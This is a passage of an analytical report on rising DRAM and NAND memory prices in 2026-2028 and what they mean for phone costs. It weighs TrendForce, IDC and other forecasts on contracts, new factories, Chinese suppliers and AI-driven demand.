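A week later TrendForce became more cautious about demand. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), a Chinese report from 27 November, describes TrendForce's base case, in which increases in conventional DRAM contract prices shrink each quarter in 2027 and may stop in the second half, before prices fall in 2028. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that TrendForce expects the decline to begin in the first quarter of 2028 and to affect every type of DRAM. As recently as 30 July, TrendForce had expected supply to tighten and prices to keep rising through 2027.

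Even in the base case, phone makers would pay far more for memory in 2027 than in 2026, because prices were still comparatively low in early 2026. If the price in the first quarter of 2026 is set at 100, the increases given earlier bring it to about 147, 170 and 191 in the next three quarters, an average of 152 for the year. If it then rises by 7.5% and 5.5% in the first two quarters of 2027 and stays flat after that, the 2027 average is about 214, which is 41% higher. This is consistent with TrendForce's forecast that DRAM revenue will grow by 69% in 2027, if memory makers also sell about 20% more memory.

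So TrendForce can be right that price increases are fading while IDC is right that 2027 will be a terrible year for phones. The delay between buying memory and selling phones adds to the problem, since makers were holding about three months' supply of mobile DRAM in the third quarter. IDC expects the average phone price to peak in the second quarter of 2028, according to Baburajan, soon after TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling.

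IDC expected memory prices to rise by another 20–30% in the fourth quarter of 2026, twice the 10–15% that TrendForce expected for conventional DRAM. The two firms may be averaging different products. But if IDC's phone forecast depends on its memory price forecast, and TrendForce's is more accurate, IDC is probably too pessimistic about early 2027.

A return to 2025 prices would take much longer. By the end of 2026, phone memory will cost about three times as much as it did at the end of 2025. If prices follow the low end of TrendForce's ranges, they will be 3.2 times their end-of-2025 level at the end of 2027. If they then fell 10% a quarter, they would not return to that level until the end of 2030. If they fell 20% a quarter, roughly the pace of the slump in late 2022 and early 2023, they would return to it in mid-2029.

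A $99 phone needs a smaller fall in memory prices. In the previous section's example, the cost of its memory has to drop from $70 to $41. If memory prices follow the same path, that cost rises to about $80 by the end of 2027. The phone then becomes viable again in the third quarter of 2028 if prices fall 20% a quarter, or a year later if they fall 10% a quarter.

### Storage could get cheaper first

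NAND flash may bring phone makers some relief as early as 2027. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter and the decline to spread to all types in the second. Manufacturers are adding factory space and stacking more layers of memory cells on each chip, which should increase supply by 25–30%. Chinese cloud companies have also cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives by more than North American companies have increased theirs.

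In Counterpoint's mid-priced phone, storage costs about four-fifths as much as DRAM, so a 10% fall in storage prices would offset an 8% rise in DRAM prices. That 8% is the low end of TrendForce's forecast for the whole of 2027. Memory costs for such a phone could therefore level off at the start of 2027 or soon after, though they would still be very high.

IDC was less hopeful in August, when it said NAND and DRAM costs were both rising and expected memory prices to keep increasing until at least 2028. NAND contract prices for the first half of 2027 will be an early test of the two views.

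Spot prices have begun to slip. 권 (2026) reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that a common NAND wafer was 3.2% cheaper on 23 November than at the previous count, and that two common PC memory chips fell by just under 1% on 27 November. Drops this small could easily reverse, and most phone makers buy at contract prices, not spot prices.

### A lasting rise or another cycle

IDC argues that the rise in costs will last, and its first reason is long-term contracts. SK Hynix told investors in October that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including deals still under discussion, it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. New capacity is also likely to go to AI and servers first, Gangwar reported, so phone makers could stay short of memory even as world supply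 grows.

DRAM may also remain expensive after the shortage eases. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM sells for almost the same price as conventional DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make. TechInsights expects HBM's price to rise above that of conventional DRAM again. Memory makers could then respond to falling phone memory prices by moving wafers to HBM, which would limit the fall. TechInsights expects the three largest makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, with margins settling above those of past cycles.

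But profits that large give every memory maker the money and a reason to expand. TrendForce expects DRAM supply to grow strongly through 2028 while growth in server shipments slows. Prices then have to fall until someone buys the extra memory. PC and phone makers have little room to absorb further price increases, so memory makers can't count on them to replace lost server orders at today's prices.

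Long-term agreements are weaker evidence for a lasting shortage than they appear. Deals still under discussion may never become sales, and a supplier negotiating them benefits if customers fear that supply will run out. The agreements can also slow price changes. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, expected them to moderate increases in server memory prices in the third quarter of 2026, and they may also moderate later falls.

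Industry sources in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Total production can hardly halve in a year when TrendForce expects it to grow, so the sources probably mean the memory left over for buyers without long-term agreements, such as the companies that assemble memory modules for PCs. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), which features Gerry Chen, the head of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, links a worsening shortage in 2027 to the growing number of these agreements. A small phone maker that buys on the open market could face the same shortage while Apple and Samsung have enough.

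The evidence suggests that DRAM prices will follow a cycle and probably start falling in 2028, if not sooner. But it also supports IDC's view that they won't soon return to 2025 levels. Getting back there before 2030 would take falls averaging almost 14% a quarter through 2028 and 2029, and nothing in TrendForce's base case suggests a collapse on that scale.

### New factories

Most of the relief from new factories will come too late for phones sold in 2027. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would start producing wafers in mid-2027. Samsung had announced a month earlier that its next factory in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, would start operating in 2028. After a factory starts producing wafers, customers have to test the chips, and production takes several more quarters to build up.

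Existing factories can add supply sooner by moving to newer manufacturing processes, which fit more memory on each wafer. TrendForce's forecast of strong growth from 2026 to 2028 relies on both this and new capacity. For phone makers, the main uncertainty is how much of the additional output will be mobile DRAM. Counterpoint expected mobile DRAM prices to rise again in early 2027 because manufacturers were still prioritising AI and server products, but it expected memory prices to stabilise around the middle of that year.

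IDC originally expected prices to stabilise then. Its February date may turn out to be right for DRAM, but with prices at several times their late-2025 level.

### Chinese memory makers

China has two large memory makers, CXMT for DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) for NAND. YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%, according to Counterpoint figures that 권 cites. TrendForce has noticed YMTC becoming more flexible in price negotiations, which is one reason to take the forecast of cheaper storage seriously.

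CXMT matters more for cheap phones because it makes mobile DRAM. In December 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) described mobile memory as CXMT's main focus, but forecast that the company's expansion would slow until it finished new factories. By late January, CXMT was concentrating on high-capacity server-type memory and HBM, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Chinese AI companies also need memory, and CXMT, like Samsung, has reason to serve its most profitable customers first.

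EconoTimes reported in mid-November that most of China's planned chip factory expansion should be available within two years and could lower DRAM contract prices. IDC expects relief to begin at roughly the same time.

US restrictions make it harder for American companies to use this supply. The Pentagon blacklist includes some of the suppliers Apple has reportedly approached, but it doesn't by itself forbid private companies from buying their chips. Starting in December 2027, a US law from December 2022 will restrict federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC. Apple could avoid the problem by using Chinese memory only in phones for certain countries, such as China, though this would complicate its supply chain.

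Apple may not need CXMT much if it can get enough memory from Samsung. South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper reported in November that Apple and Samsung were close to a multiyear DRAM agreement starting in 2027. A deal with either supplier would secure memory for Apple's phones without adding to the world's supply. A CXMT deal could still help other buyers if having a large, reliable customer persuades CXMT to expand production.

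### If AI spending slows

AI spending can shorten or prolong the shortage more than any other factor. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. These August figures imply that the companies' spending on memory will more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9%.

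Cloud companies seem unlikely to accept this for long, since they can't use memory without processors and buildings. They would have to raise their budgets further, buy less memory or pay less for it. TrendForce has since lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND.

In early October, some cloud companies in China became the first to cut their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM outside long-term agreements. North American companies quickly bought the DRAM they gave up, so the shortage continued. Those purchases are a good sign of how strong American demand was in late 2026, but they also leave the market more dependent on a few buyers.

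TrendForce named several things that could weaken demand for memory, すまほん!! reported. The results of the US midterm elections could slow data centre construction, and Nvidia could become less willing to finance neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. The US Commerce Department has also restricted advanced AI chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Such rules could reduce demand in Asia and leave more memory for phones.

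In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario for memory makers, which would benefit phone buyers, server makers cut their orders and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks. Conventional DRAM prices then start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027, only one quarter earlier than in the base case, but the declines get steeper in 2028. Companies added to the price rise by stockpiling memory out of fear, and using up those stocks would deepen the fall.

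Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung executive, played down the risk in November by saying that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market. If he meant 8% of memory demand, halving their orders would remove 4% of demand, as much as the entire DRAM shortage that GF Securities estimated in February. The shortage has probably grown since then, and larger cloud companies might buy the spare memory, as they did when Chinese companies cut back. Still, since a small shortage has multiplied prices, they could fall without a collapse in AI spending.

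A slowdown in AI might not help phone and PC buyers immediately. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools off. Phone makers would first have to use up the expensive memory they had already bought, and many would want to rebuild their margins before cutting prices. Competition should eventually push them to pass on the savings, probably sooner for phones at $200–400, where many brands compete, than for the cheapest phones, where few brands may be left.
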